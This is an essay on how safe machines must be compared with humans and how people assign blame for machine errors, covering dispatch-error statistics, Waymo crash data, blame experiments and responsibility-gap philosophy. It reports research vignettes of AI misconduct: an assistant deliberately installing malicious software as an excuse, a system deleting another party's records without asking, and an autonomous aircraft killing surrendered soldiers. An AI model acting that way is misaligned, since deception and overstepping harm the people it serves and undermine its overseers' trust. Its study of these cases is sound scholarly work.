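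A machine that makes independent errors in 1% of a million decisions would make about 10,000 errors, with a standard deviation of about 100. It would clearly be safer. But every copy of a machine runs the same software, so its errors may not be independent. A machine with a 99% chance of making no errors and a 1% chance of a fault that makes all million decisions wrong would also average 10,000 errors, but with a standard deviation of about 99,500.

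If an error has probability *p* in each of *n* cases, and *r* is the correlation between errors in any two cases, the total number of errors has variance *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*], and the standard deviation is the square root of that. For independent errors *r* is 0, and for the all-or-nothing machine, which errs in every case or in none, it is 1.

Human errors aren't entirely independent either. Dispatchers share training manuals and punctuality targets, and a bad guideline can mislead all of them. If the correlation between their errors were only 0.01, the standard deviation of their total would rise from 140 to about 14,000, though the machine's total would still vary far more.

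A planner who cares only about the expected number of deaths will choose the all-or-nothing machine, because it halves that number. But a million deaths in a year might cause further harm that 20,000 would not, for instance if people stopped calling for ambulances. On the other hand, a disaster on this scale would be impossible to miss, while a steady 20,000 deaths a year might never lead to reform.

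The planner also needs to know that the chance of a fault really is 1%. The human error rate is easy to estimate, because 10,000 cases contain about 200 errors. But suppose the machine's fault lies dormant until something triggers it, such as a date, an update or a heatwave, and the chance of a trigger is 1% a year. The machine would have a 99% chance of getting through its first year without an error. If the chance of a trigger were 3%, it would still have a 97% chance of a perfect year, but it would average 30,000 errors a year, more than people make. A perfect year therefore hardly helps the planner tell whether the machine is safer or more dangerous than people.

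This is a better argument for transparency than the complaint that machines can't explain themselves. The 1% chance of a shared fault amounts to an average of 10,000 deaths a year. If inspection would find such faults more than half the time, an inspectable machine would be worth accepting even if it made 5,000 more scattered errors.

### Staged release and varied designs

The planner can also reduce the risk by changing how the country introduces the machine. If any fault would be obvious immediately, the country could let the machine handle 10,000 cases first and return the other 990,000 to humans if it failed. A faulty machine would then make 10,000 errors, and humans would make about 19,800. The country could also buy ten machines from different developers, each with an independent 1% chance of a fault, and give each a tenth of the cases.

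| Who handles the million cases | Average errors | Standard deviation | Possible totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, erring independently | 20,000 | 140 | Nearly always close to 20,000 |
| One machine | 10,000 | 99,500 | 99% chance of none, 1% chance of a million |
| One machine, after a trial of 10,000 cases | 300 | 3,000 | 99% chance of none, 1% chance of about 29,800 |
| Ten machines with independent faults | 10,000 | 31,500 | 90% chance of none, 9% chance of 100,000, under 1% chance of more |

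Staged release lowers both the average harm and its spread, because humans take over when the machine fails. Using ten designs instead of one doesn't change the average. At least one failure becomes almost ten times as likely, but each failure does a tenth of the harm. This reduces the spread only if the developers make different mistakes, which they may not do if they all start from the same language model.

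A trial doesn't reveal a dormant fault, so someone has to keep monitoring the machine, and the country has to keep enough trained dispatchers to replace it. Supervisors would probably notice within hours if every ambulance went to the wrong patient, but they might take years to notice a fault that affected only stroke patients, because each death would look like bad luck.

### Which human to compare it with

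"Safer than a human" can mean safer than an average human, a careful one or an expert. Suppose nine in ten dispatchers err in 1% of cases and the tenth errs in 11%. A machine that errs in 1% of cases would err half as often as the average of 2%, but it would be no better than most of the staff. It would save many lives, but only if it replaced the worst dispatcher.

If the machine would replace every dispatcher, their average performance is the right benchmark, because whether the machine reduces deaths depends on how they would have performed. But the city might get the same benefit by retraining the tenth dispatcher, so comparing the machine with a careful dispatcher helps the city decide whether a machine is the best remedy. Comparing it with an expert makes sense only if the city could staff its call centre with experts.

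Cities don't hold people to any of these standards before letting them start. A new dispatcher may make more mistakes than average in her first year, and new drivers get licences even though they are more likely to crash than experienced ones. This is partly because a job or licence is valuable to the person who gets it. Unless a machine has interests of its own, it loses nothing by waiting, so it has no similar claim to start work while it is still worse than average.

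How safe a driverless car seems depends heavily on the benchmark. The taxi company Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% lower, or 841 fewer injury crashes over the distance driven.

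Waymo's benchmark is the average of all drivers on similar streets, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones. The company sometimes compares its cars' ability to avoid collisions with that of a modeled driver who is sober and watching the road. But it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Even if careful driving halved the human crash rate, Waymo's would still be about 64% lower.

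An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers, though the difference was smaller. It covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans, a rate 68% lower, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and only 35% in San Francisco. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate in Austin was higher than the human one.

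In Waymo's own figures, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes, at 90%, and Austin's is 84%. These figures needn't conflict with the institute's analysis, which counted crashes serious enough to report to the police, whether or not anyone was hurt, and used data only up to 2024. Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Still, a regulator that required cars to be 50% safer than humans in every city could pass or fail Waymo's cars in San Francisco, depending on which analysis it used.

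### The ban on freeways

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had driven into the same construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) adds that another car appeared to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break. The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" because workers are present in construction zones.

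Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the human benchmark excludes freeways, so the figure is not evidence of how safe the cars are on freeways, where the department banned them. The department left the rest of Waymo's permit in place. A permission standard can apply to just one kind of road or emergency call. For example, a city could let a machine dispatch on ordinary nights but not after an explosion.

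Waymo's cars run the same software, so a mistake by three of them is evidence about the whole fleet. If three human drivers had entered the closure, the police might have fined them, but nobody would have suggested banning all Californians from freeways, because three bad drivers reveal little about the others. This difference justifies a fleet-wide response to Waymo's mistake, even if the three cars are judged no more harshly than three careless people.

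Shared software should also make faults easier to fix, because one good update improves every car. But KQED reports that the department had already imposed restrictions and Waymo had already taken corrective action after similar incidents on 18 May. The ban will last until the company shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo also stopped its freeway rides outside California. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the halt in California was the company's second there in 2026.

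### Risks that people don't choose

Many people think that risks imposed on others should be lower than those people choose for themselves, because consent makes a difference. A climber, for example, may accept a danger that her employer couldn't force on her. A passenger in a driverless taxi has chosen to ride in it, but a cyclist in the next lane and a man digging up the road haven't consented to the risk it poses to them.

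This principle doesn't automatically count against machines, since human drivers also impose risks on cyclists. By Waymo's figures, its cars have 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists than human drivers do, and 93% fewer with pedestrians. So for people who never chose to share the road with the cars, the reduction in crashes seems to be even larger than the overall figure. But construction workers on freeways may face a danger that human drivers rarely create and that Waymo's benchmark doesn't cover.

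People who call an ambulance don't choose the dispatcher, so any risk from a dispatching machine is imposed on them. A lower average error rate could also hide a higher risk for some callers. Suppose the machine halves the overall error rate from 2% to 1%, but the rate rises to 3% for the tenth of callers who have strong accents. Those callers could reasonably object that they had been put at greater risk to make other people safer. The city could meet this objection by sending their calls to a human dispatcher, which would save more lives than either using the machine for everyone or rejecting it.

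### The cost of waiting

A stricter standard delays the machine, and people die during the delay. Suppose a machine that makes scattered fatal errors in 1% of cases is ready now, but the country requires a rate of 0.5%, which developers will reach in two years whether or not the country uses the first version. With a million cases a year, humans would make 40,000 fatal errors over those two years, and the first version would make 20,000. Waiting would therefore cause 20,000 more deaths without getting the country the better machine any sooner.

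The usual reply is that a strict standard makes developers work faster. It might, but in this example it would save lives only if it cut the development time by more than two-thirds. If developers finished in one year instead of two, humans would make 20,000 errors in the first year and machines would make 5,000 in the second, which is still 5,000 more than if the country had used the first version.

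A 2017 RAND Corporation report reached a similar conclusion about driverless cars. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) describes how the report compared policies that would allow the cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average driver. Over 30 years, the 10% policy would save hundreds of thousands more lives than waiting for near-perfect cars, partly because early use would provide data for improving them.

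These calculations depend on regulators knowing how safe the machine is. Shariff and colleagues cite another RAND estimate, that establishing this for cars could take billions of miles of driving. The smaller the safety advantage, the more miles it takes, so regulators may not be able to confirm that a car is 10% safer until a great many people are already using it. The calculations also leave out shared faults, which could affect every call. A short delay to look for such a fault may be well justified, even though a long delay for a machine with scattered errors is hard to defend.

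### Why people demand more than parity

A safer machine can save lives only if people use it. Shariff and colleagues surveyed Americans about how safe a driverless car would have to be before they would ride in one. Of the 1,745 people in the first study's analysis, only 11% would accept a car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

One reason is that people overrate their own driving. The typical respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. People who rated themselves more highly also demanded more of the car. In the second study, the median respondent claimed to drive more safely than 76% of Americans. Someone who really is that good has good reason to reject a car only slightly better than average, but most of these people can't be right.

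People also asked more of machines than of other humans. In the third study, with 1,925 people, the average respondent wanted a human taxi driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a driverless car to be safer than 79%. The researchers told half of the participants that most people overestimate their own abilities. These participants rated their own driving about 12 percentage points lower and demanded less safety from human drivers, but they hardly changed their demands on driverless cars. Overconfidence therefore doesn't explain all of the difference.

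Shariff and colleagues attribute the rest to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a program even when it performs as well as a person. Another possible explanation is that respondents didn't quite believe the safety figure they were asked to imagine. They know roughly how a human driver could go wrong, and they may have suspected that a machine could fail in ways not reflected in the figure. That suspicion would be an informal version of Hill's argument, and it isn't obviously irrational.

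Some preferences are harder to defend, such as betrayal aversion, people's special dislike of harm from things that are supposed to protect them. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants chose between a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working and one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Many chose the first, although the second was less likely to fail them overall. A dispatching machine that saves thousands of patients but occasionally kills one through a software fault could provoke the same reaction.

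The surveys asked people what they would choose for themselves, which doesn't settle what a government should permit. They also asked about imaginary cars, and Shariff and colleagues note that passengers often relax quickly once they are in a real one. But public opinion can affect how many lives a machine saves. If a machine makes one shocking error in its first month and the city council withdraws it, errors return to the human rate. A city might therefore sensibly ask for more than a slight improvement on its dispatchers at the start, even if it believes a slight improvement would be good enough.

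## How people actually blame machines and the humans around them

The surveys about driverless cars asked how safe a car must be before people would ride in it. Other experiments have asked whom people blame after a machine has done harm. Their results seem to conflict, since people judged machines more harshly than humans in some experiments and more leniently in others. Much of the conflict may arise because the researchers asked different questions and only some experiments gave participants a human to blame instead.

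### A runaway train and a shared car

In an experiment published in 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues described a coal mine train that has lost its brakes and will hit a wall with four miners aboard. Either a repairman or an advanced repair robot can switch it onto a side track, where it would kill one miner. *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants blamed the human for switching the train and the robot for not switching it. They apparently expected the robot, but not the human, to save as many people as possible.

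The finding may not be reliable. When Hidalgo and colleagues asked 200 people the same questions, they found only a slight difference in the same direction, which could have been due to chance.

Studies of driving also disagree. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two of them. Awad and colleagues (2020) found that when a human and an automated system shared the driving and both made mistakes, people blamed the human more. Franklin and colleagues (2021) found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) describes another study, in which Hong asked 248 people about accidents of varying severity. Participants consistently blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, and assigned more blame when accidents were severe.

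One possible explanation is that people look for a human to blame first. Awad's participants had both a human and a machine to blame for the same crash, but when a machine drives alone, there is nobody in the car to blame. If so, a machine that dispatches ambulances might get less blame for the same mistake when a supervisor is watching.

### Judging machines by what happens

Hidalgo and colleagues ran dozens of experiments with 5,904 Americans, who read about either a human's action or the same action by a machine. Participants tended to judge the machine more harshly when someone was physically hurt, and the human more harshly when the action was unfair, such as a biased hiring decision. The researchers summarize that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

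Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, tested this summary on 625 people in Britain. Participants read about Alice, who was either a human or a machine, and rated nine of her actions for wrongness, harm and intention. In one, she swerves to avoid a falling tree and seriously injures a pedestrian. The researchers then fitted an equation that predicts how wrong an action seems (*W*) from its harm (*H*) and intention (*I*), on scales from 0 to 1:

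- for a human, *W* = 0.161 + 0.204 *H* + 0.372 *I* + 0.226 *HI*
- for a machine, *W* = 0.199 + 0.334 *H* + 0.216 *I* + 0.158 *HI*

The equations give these predictions for three extreme cases:

| Action | Wrongness if human | Wrongness if machine |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm, no intention | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Severe harm, full intention | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| No harm, full intention | 0.53 | 0.42 |

People are therefore harsher on the machine for an accident and on the human for something done on purpose. When the harm is severe, the two predictions are equal at an intention of 0.75. Hidalgo points out in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* that simple favouritism towards humans would give the human the same advantage in every case. The equations are only a rough guide, though, as they account for about half of the variation in judgements of humans and about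 a quarter in judgements of machines.

In the example of the two towns, a human and a machine each believed a caller who mistook her husband's heart attack for indigestion. People seem to excuse the human more readily for this kind of accident. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest this is partly because people usually think a human either fully intended an outcome or didn't intend it at all, but see a machine as partly intending it. The fact that it was an accident then counts fully in the human's favor but only partly in the machine's.

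Zhang and colleagues also varied how they described the machine. When they described it as better able to plan and act, people judged it more as they would a human. Describing it as more able to feel had no such effect. These participants apparently cared more about the capacities that Semler considers essential to moral agency than about the sentience that Véliz requires, though this doesn't settle which philosopher is right.

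### The robot that knew about the pollution

Stuart and Kneer (2021) got a rather different result in *Guilty Artificial Minds*. Each of their 513 American participants read one of 12 versions of a story in which Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that can make its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Either a dry season makes the pollution severe and many people fall ill, or heavy rain dilutes it and nobody does.

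Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution mattered far more than anything else. People thought it wrong to use the fertiliser knowingly but not in ignorance, whatever kind of agent Jarvis was. They thought the robot knew about as much as the employee did. They didn't prefer more cautious wording for the robot, such as that it "had information" about the pollution, even though they could have chosen it.

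When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They even blamed a robot that knowingly took the risk less when people fell ill than when lucky weather prevented harm. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect. They favour the explanation that real victims make people look for a human who is really responsible, and so blame the robot less. They worry that a robot learning from such feedback might come to prefer riskier actions.

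The evidence for this effect is weak. Only about 43 people read each version, and the difference between the lucky and unlucky robots was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it didn't. The effect also conflicts with Hong's finding that people assigned more blame for worse accidents.

Stuart and Kneer's results are easier to reconcile with those of Hidalgo and colleagues. Zhang's equations predict how wrong an action seems, and someone can think a robot acted wrongly but still want to blame its owner. Jarvis also worked for a company that participants could hold responsible.

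### When one assistant misbehaves

Manoli and colleagues studied whether one agent's wrongdoing changes what people think of others like it. In their story, an assistant deliberately installs malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind, disrupting its colleagues' work. In a neutral version, it installs ordinary software. In the first study, 720 American participants read about either a chatbot or a human personal assistant. The misconduct made people expect worse behaviour from that kind of assistant in general, by similar amounts for chatbots and humans.

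In the second study, 684 participants read about an assistant, this time named Ezal, that was either an AI or a human. They rated how likely AIs in general and humans in general were to behave immorally, on a seven-point scale. AIs scored 2.5 after the neutral story and 3.6 after the AI's misconduct. Humans scored about 4.1 whether or not the human Ezal had misbehaved. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. But even after reading about an AI that misbehaved, participants expected worse behaviour from humans than from AIs. They also judged Ezal itself less harshly when it was an AI.

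The asymmetry may be fair. People have met thousands of humans but have less experience of AIs, so a dishonest AI assistant gives them more new information than a dishonest human one. Copies of the same system also share faults, so a mistake by three Waymo cars was evidence about the whole fleet. But a chatbot's misconduct is weak evidence about a dispatching machine that another company built for another purpose, so people who trusted the machine less because of it would be generalising too far.

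### Paying to punish

People can say that someone deserves blame without giving anything up, so Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) used real money in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* Sixty people chose either to keep 100 points or to keep 60 and give 40 to a charity. Some first read advice, written by a human or GPT-4, to be selfish or generous. Another 633 people, representative of the US population, could then punish them. Each punisher could spend up to 20 points, and each point spent took three points from the decision-maker.

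On average, people spent 5.4 points to punish a selfish choice that someone had made without advice, 6.1 if the person had ignored advice to be generous, and 4.3 if the person had followed advice to be selfish. Whether the advice came from a human or from GPT-4 made no significant difference. A supervisor who followed a dispatching machine's bad advice might therefore get about as much leniency as one who followed a colleague's.

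Participants also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser. When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, they assigned 38% of the responsibility to a human adviser and 36% to GPT-4. Leib and colleagues suggest that this difference may have been too small for participants to pay to act on, or that participants may have focused on the decision-maker when punishing. Participants could not punish the adviser.

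Some people want to punish machines. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews the small amount of research on this. Lima and colleagues found that people wanted to punish AI systems that caused harm, although they doubted it would work as retribution or deterrence. In an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra, people gave up some of their own money so that a computer that had cheated them would get less, though they later recognised that money means nothing to a computer.

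Ungless and colleagues warn that a "satisfaction gap" could arise if the law's response to harm by AI leaves victims dissatisfied. They present this as a question for future experiments. Even if the gap is real, it wouldn't show that the machine deserved punishment, since punishing an innocent person can also satisfy a victim.

### Dividing the fault three times

Nguyen and colleagues asked what happens to a machine's share of the blame when no one can legally assign it to the machine. They recruited 199 Americans with university degrees to act as jurors and first taught them a simplified legal test of fault. Under this test, a party is at fault if it took less than reasonable care, reasonable care would probably have prevented the harm, and such harm was foreseeable.

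Each participant then judged two of four cases. In each case the victim had lost $100,000, and neither the AI's user nor its deployer had meant any harm:

- *Fake kidnapping*: A fan makes fake recordings of an influencer's voice, one of them with AI. A scammer uses one of the recordings to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped.
- *Weight-loss plan*: A man with a kidney condition follows an AI system's diet and a friend's advice to fast, ignoring the system's warning to see a doctor.
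- *Leaked manuscript*: An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long passages for other users.
- *Data loss*: A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website. It deletes his neighbour's business records from their shared server without asking.

The experiment had three phases. In phase 1, participants divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Before phase 2, the researchers told participants that the AI system was not a legal person and couldn't bear fault, and participants divided the fault again among the other three. Before phase 3, participants learned how the law converts fault into money. They then divided the fault once more while a calculator showed who would pay how much.

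In phase 1, 69 of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks in both cases (36%) assigned some fault to the AI system at least once. Jurors did so in nearly 40% of answers about the manuscript and the deleted data, but in only 16% of those about the kidnapping and 10% of those about the diet. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for the data loss because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". Another gave it less, reasoning that teaching it to behave was the deployer's job. Jurors who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they use every day were hardly more likely to blame the one in the case.

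In total, 97 answers put some fault on the AI system. Nguyen and colleagues call it blame leakage if that fault moved to the victim or the user in phase 2. Three jurors who began with the same division in the manuscript case show why leakage is hard to measure:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, phase 1 | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, phase 2 | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
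| Juror B, phase 2 | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, phase 2 | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved all of the AI system's 15% to the deployer, so nothing leaked. Juror C more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the deployer's, which is leakage on any reasonable definition. Juror B scaled up the other three shares proportionally to total 100%. In Juror B's case, 8 of the 15 percentage points leaked, 2 to the victim and 6 to the user, if the deployer should answer for its machine as an employer answers for an employee. None leaked if removing the AI system should leave the other parties' relative shares unchanged.

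Under the baseline that assigns all of the machine's fault to the deployer, Nguyen and colleagues found leakage in 71 of 97 answers (73%). The blame went only to the victim in 23 of these, only to the user in 31 and to both in 17. Under the proportional baseline, they found leakage in 26 of 95 answers (27%), after excluding two that had blamed only the AI system. The other 45 answers count as leakage only if the deployer should take all of the machine's fault, which the researchers don't necessarily believe. The lower figure is therefore better evidence that jurors actually shifted blame to the victim or the user.

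Even 27% may be too high, because no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI system on the list both times. Some people change their answers when asked again, and any random change that put more blame on the victim or the user would count as leakage.

Leakage can cost victims money. If a court reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault, the author in the manuscript case would get $90,000 from Juror A and $75,000 from Juror C. Something similar could happen to the woman who mistook her husband's heart attack for indigestion. Suppose a juror gives her 10% of the fault and the dispatching machine 15%, and the judge then explains that the machine can't be at fault. The juror might raise her share to 25%, although he has learned nothing new about what she did.

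Phase 3 tested whether jurors would change their findings to help victims. Under some legal rules, a tiny difference in fault has a large effect. One such rule gives nothing to a victim who bears half the fault. Jurors who had learned a rule of this kind moved their findings across its threshold in 10 of 258 answers, nine times in the victim's favour. Jurors who had learned only gradual rules crossed the same thresholds in 3 of 131 answers.

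Those who crossed a threshold and gave reasons never mentioned the money. One reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49% while repeating the same reasons. Another assumed, with no support in the case, that the deployer had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe, and so raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to make it liable for the full damages.

### Bias or a real difference

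Hidalgo and colleagues say they are describing how people judge machines, not how people should judge them. Stuart and Kneer reply to this kind of caution that public opinion often decides who is blameworthy. Public opinion does decide who gets blamed, but people can blame the wrong person.

An experiment can show that people are biased against machines only if the human and the machine it compares are alike in every way that matters morally. Most of these experiments gave participants little information about the machine, so they had to guess what it could do. Many probably assumed it had little moral agency. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 Americans rated 26 entities. Among the AIs, a self-driving Tesla scored highest for moral agency, about the same as a chimpanzee and lower than a corporation.

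People who see machines this way have good reason to judge them by outcomes. A faulty lift has no intentions, so people need only consider how much harm it does and whether someone can repair it. The parity claim isn't about such machines. Zhang's participants also judged a machine more like a human when they thought it more capable of planning and acting, as they should if these capacities matter. They would be mistaken only if they treated a machine that really was a moral agent like a lift.

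People may also judge a self-driving car's accidents more harshly because they believe it reacts faster than a person. Expecting more from an agent that can do more is consistent with parity, but the harsher judgement is unfair if the car had no more time or control than a person would have had.

Other patterns are harder to defend. A robot that knowingly risks poisoning people doesn't become less blameworthy because they fall ill, and an author doesn't become more careless because a machine can't be blamed under the law. These reactions may be understandable attempts to find someone who can answer for the harm, but they are poor evidence of who deserves blame.

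Stuart and Kneer came closest to testing the parity claim directly, because they told participants exactly what Jarvis knew. When the robot and the employee had the same knowledge, people thought their actions were about equally wrong. This is modest evidence that people will apply the same conduct standard to a machine once they believe it understood what it was doing, even if they would still rather blame a human.

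## Whether anyone is responsible for a machine's errors

When a machine makes an error, there may be no human who deserves the blame. Suppose a machine that dispatches ambulances keeps learning while in service. Over the summer it learns from thousands of calls that people who report only a headache rarely need an ambulance, so it stops asking them whether anyone else at home feels ill. In November a woman calls about a headache caused by carbon monoxide leaking from her boiler. The machine sends the only ambulance to a man with a sprained ankle, and the woman dies.

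The developer can say that the software learned as it was supposed to. The call centre followed the manual, and the supervisor on duty never heard the call. If the machine isn't a moral agent, it can't be to blame either. Philosophers disagree about whether such a case leaves a responsibility gap, and whether that gap would matter.

### Machines that nobody can predict

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people normally divide responsibility for machines. A manual describes what a machine will do, so users are responsible for the results as long as it works as described. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

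A machine that learns in service doesn't fit this division, because no manual can list what it will do. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The argument runs roughly as follows:

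1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires them to be able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns in service changes the rules by which it acts, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
3. Therefore, neither of them is responsible for the harm it does in such a case.
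4. The machine isn't responsible either.
5. Therefore, nobody is responsible.

Matthias concentrates on the people involved, so the fourth premise only states what his conclusion requires. He doesn't think society can realistically give up such machines. He also points out that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so its errors don't show that someone built it badly.

The second premise doesn't distinguish between predicting a particular error and predicting a kind of error. The developer couldn't have known that the machine would fail this particular woman, but the developer could have known that what the machine learned from summer calls might be wrong in winter, when people turn on their boilers. It could have tested the machine on the previous winter's calls or stopped it from dropping safety questions. Another of Matthias's examples has the same weakness. A robot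 dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child and injures him. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen the galloping, but the manufacturer could have limited the robot's speed without foreseeing it.

Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers, but he calls this a different point. It could easily be the main point for the dead woman's family, since they want to know who could have prevented her death.

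### Killer robots and the wish to punish

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) reaches a similar conclusion about weapons. He imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the aircraft has reasons, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. A human who did the same for those reasons would face trial for a war crime.

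Sparrow thinks that in a just war, someone must be able to be held responsible for the deaths of enemies. Otherwise, he says, we treat them like vermin. He argues that neither the programmers, the commanding officer nor the machine can satisfactorily be held responsible for deaths caused by autonomous weapons, so it would be wrong to use them. He accepts that every war includes accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to a weapon that typically causes such deaths.

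Matthias's argument is about unpredictability, while Sparrow's depends more on autonomy. Sparrow argues that if an agent acts on its own ends, nobody else is responsible for what it does, so the more autonomous a weapon is, the less its programmers and commanders are to blame. But he finds it hard to see how people could hold the weapon responsible, and he places such machines in a "grey area" short of full moral agency.

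His argument therefore requires a machine autonomous enough to relieve its commander of responsibility but not autonomous enough to bear any itself. It is unclear why such a machine would relieve the commander of any responsibility. The owner of a guard dog is still to blame for letting it loose in a playground, even though the dog also acts on its own desires.

John Danaher described a related problem, the retribution gap, in 2016. When a machine hurts someone, people want to punish a wrongdoer, but the machine may not be a suitable target and its makers may not deserve punishment. One danger is that people will then find a scapegoat.

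Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, distinguishes a retribution gap from a responsibility gap, which doesn't depend on whether anyone's desire for retribution is unsatisfied. The dead woman's brother might want the developer's chief engineer to go to prison, even though the engineer was only slightly careless and deserves no more than a reprimand. There would then be a retribution gap, but the brother would know exactly who was responsible and for what.

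### When an error leaves a gap

Da Silva defines a responsibility gap as a case where people have a robust intuition that someone should bear a certain amount of responsibility, but the leading theories of responsibility don't allow them to assign that much. If a storm destroys a house even though everyone took reasonable precautions, there is no gap, because it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to be responsible.

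Da Silva also discusses a more exact definition by Johannes Himmelreich. A gap exists if and only if three things are true:

- Something with merely minimal agency does an act.
- Nobody is responsible for that act.
- A human who had done it would have been responsible.

Applying the third condition means asking how we would have judged a human, which connects responsibility gaps with the parity claim. If careful dispatchers always ask whether anyone else at home feels ill, a human who had stopped asking would be to blame for the woman's death, so the machine's error could leave a gap. But if no reasonable dispatcher would have suspected carbon monoxide, a human would have had an excuse, and her death is a misfortune like one caused by a storm.

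This makes responsibility gaps rarer than errors. Suppose the machine misdirects 100 ambulances, and a careful human with the same information could have made 60 of those mistakes. At most 40 of the errors could leave a gap, even if no developer or supervisor is to blame for any of the 100.

The condition also weakens one of Matthias's examples. He first describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. Matthias says nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. He then imagines that the vehicle steers itself, using what it has learned about the terrain, and falls into a hole again. If a human driver would have made the same reasonable mistake, the second accident leaves no more of a gap in responsibility than the first.

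### Choosing to take the risk

Lauwaert and Oimann argue that a lack of control doesn't remove responsibility. A driver who knows she has epilepsy is responsible if she has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She can't control the car during the seizure, but she knew about the risk and chose to drive. Similarly, an officer who arms a child soldier is responsible if the child kills civilians, although he can't control what the child does with the gun.

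In their view, people who put an autonomous machine into service are in the same position. They can't know when it will go wrong, but they know, or should know, what kinds of harm it might do. Everyone at the call centre knew the machine might send an ambulance to the wrong person.

This is a good reply to Matthias's demand for control over each act, but its condition for blame is too easily met. The city knows that human dispatchers misdirect twice as many ambulances as the machine. If knowingly accepting a risk made the city blameworthy for every resulting death, keeping its human dispatchers would make it blameworthy for even more deaths.

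The driver seems blameworthy because the risk she took was unreasonable. If she had gone ten years without a seizure and her doctor had told her she could drive, most people would excuse her. The city likewise has to explain why it chose the machine, but if that choice was reasonable, the city can be answerable for the woman's death without being to blame for it.

Whether the developer is to blame depends on what it did before releasing the machine. If it could have tested the machine on winter calls in an afternoon but didn't, it is to blame and there is no responsibility gap. There might be a gap if it tested the machine on ten winters of calls and an unprecedented combination of events still caused an error. Lauwaert and Oimann accept that a gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

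They are less convincing when they call the user, such as a passenger in a self-driving car, the most obvious culprit. A passenger knows that cars sometimes hit cyclists, but can't inspect or change the software. The company that runs the car can do both. An inquiry into the woman's death should start with whoever could most easily have reduced the risk, and that probably wasn't the supervisor.

### Too many people to blame

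Maximilian Kiener argued in 2024 that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, not a gap. Many people may be responsible for the same harm, and the difficulty is deciding how to deal with them all.

The woman's death could easily be like this. Suppose the developer skipped the winter tests, a manager at the call centre cancelled the monthly audit to save money, and the supervisor ignored a colleague who had noticed that the machine no longer asked about other people in the house. Any one of them could have saved her, and all three are to blame. But the abundance of responsibility depends on what they did, not on how many people were involved. If all three had taken reasonable care and she had still died, each would have had a good excuse and no one would have been to blame.

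People can interpret such cases very differently. One example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. Lauwaert and Oimann mention a crew member who had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone who failed to check them, and the ship's designers. They conclude that several people were responsible, though it was hard to establish how much each was responsible for.

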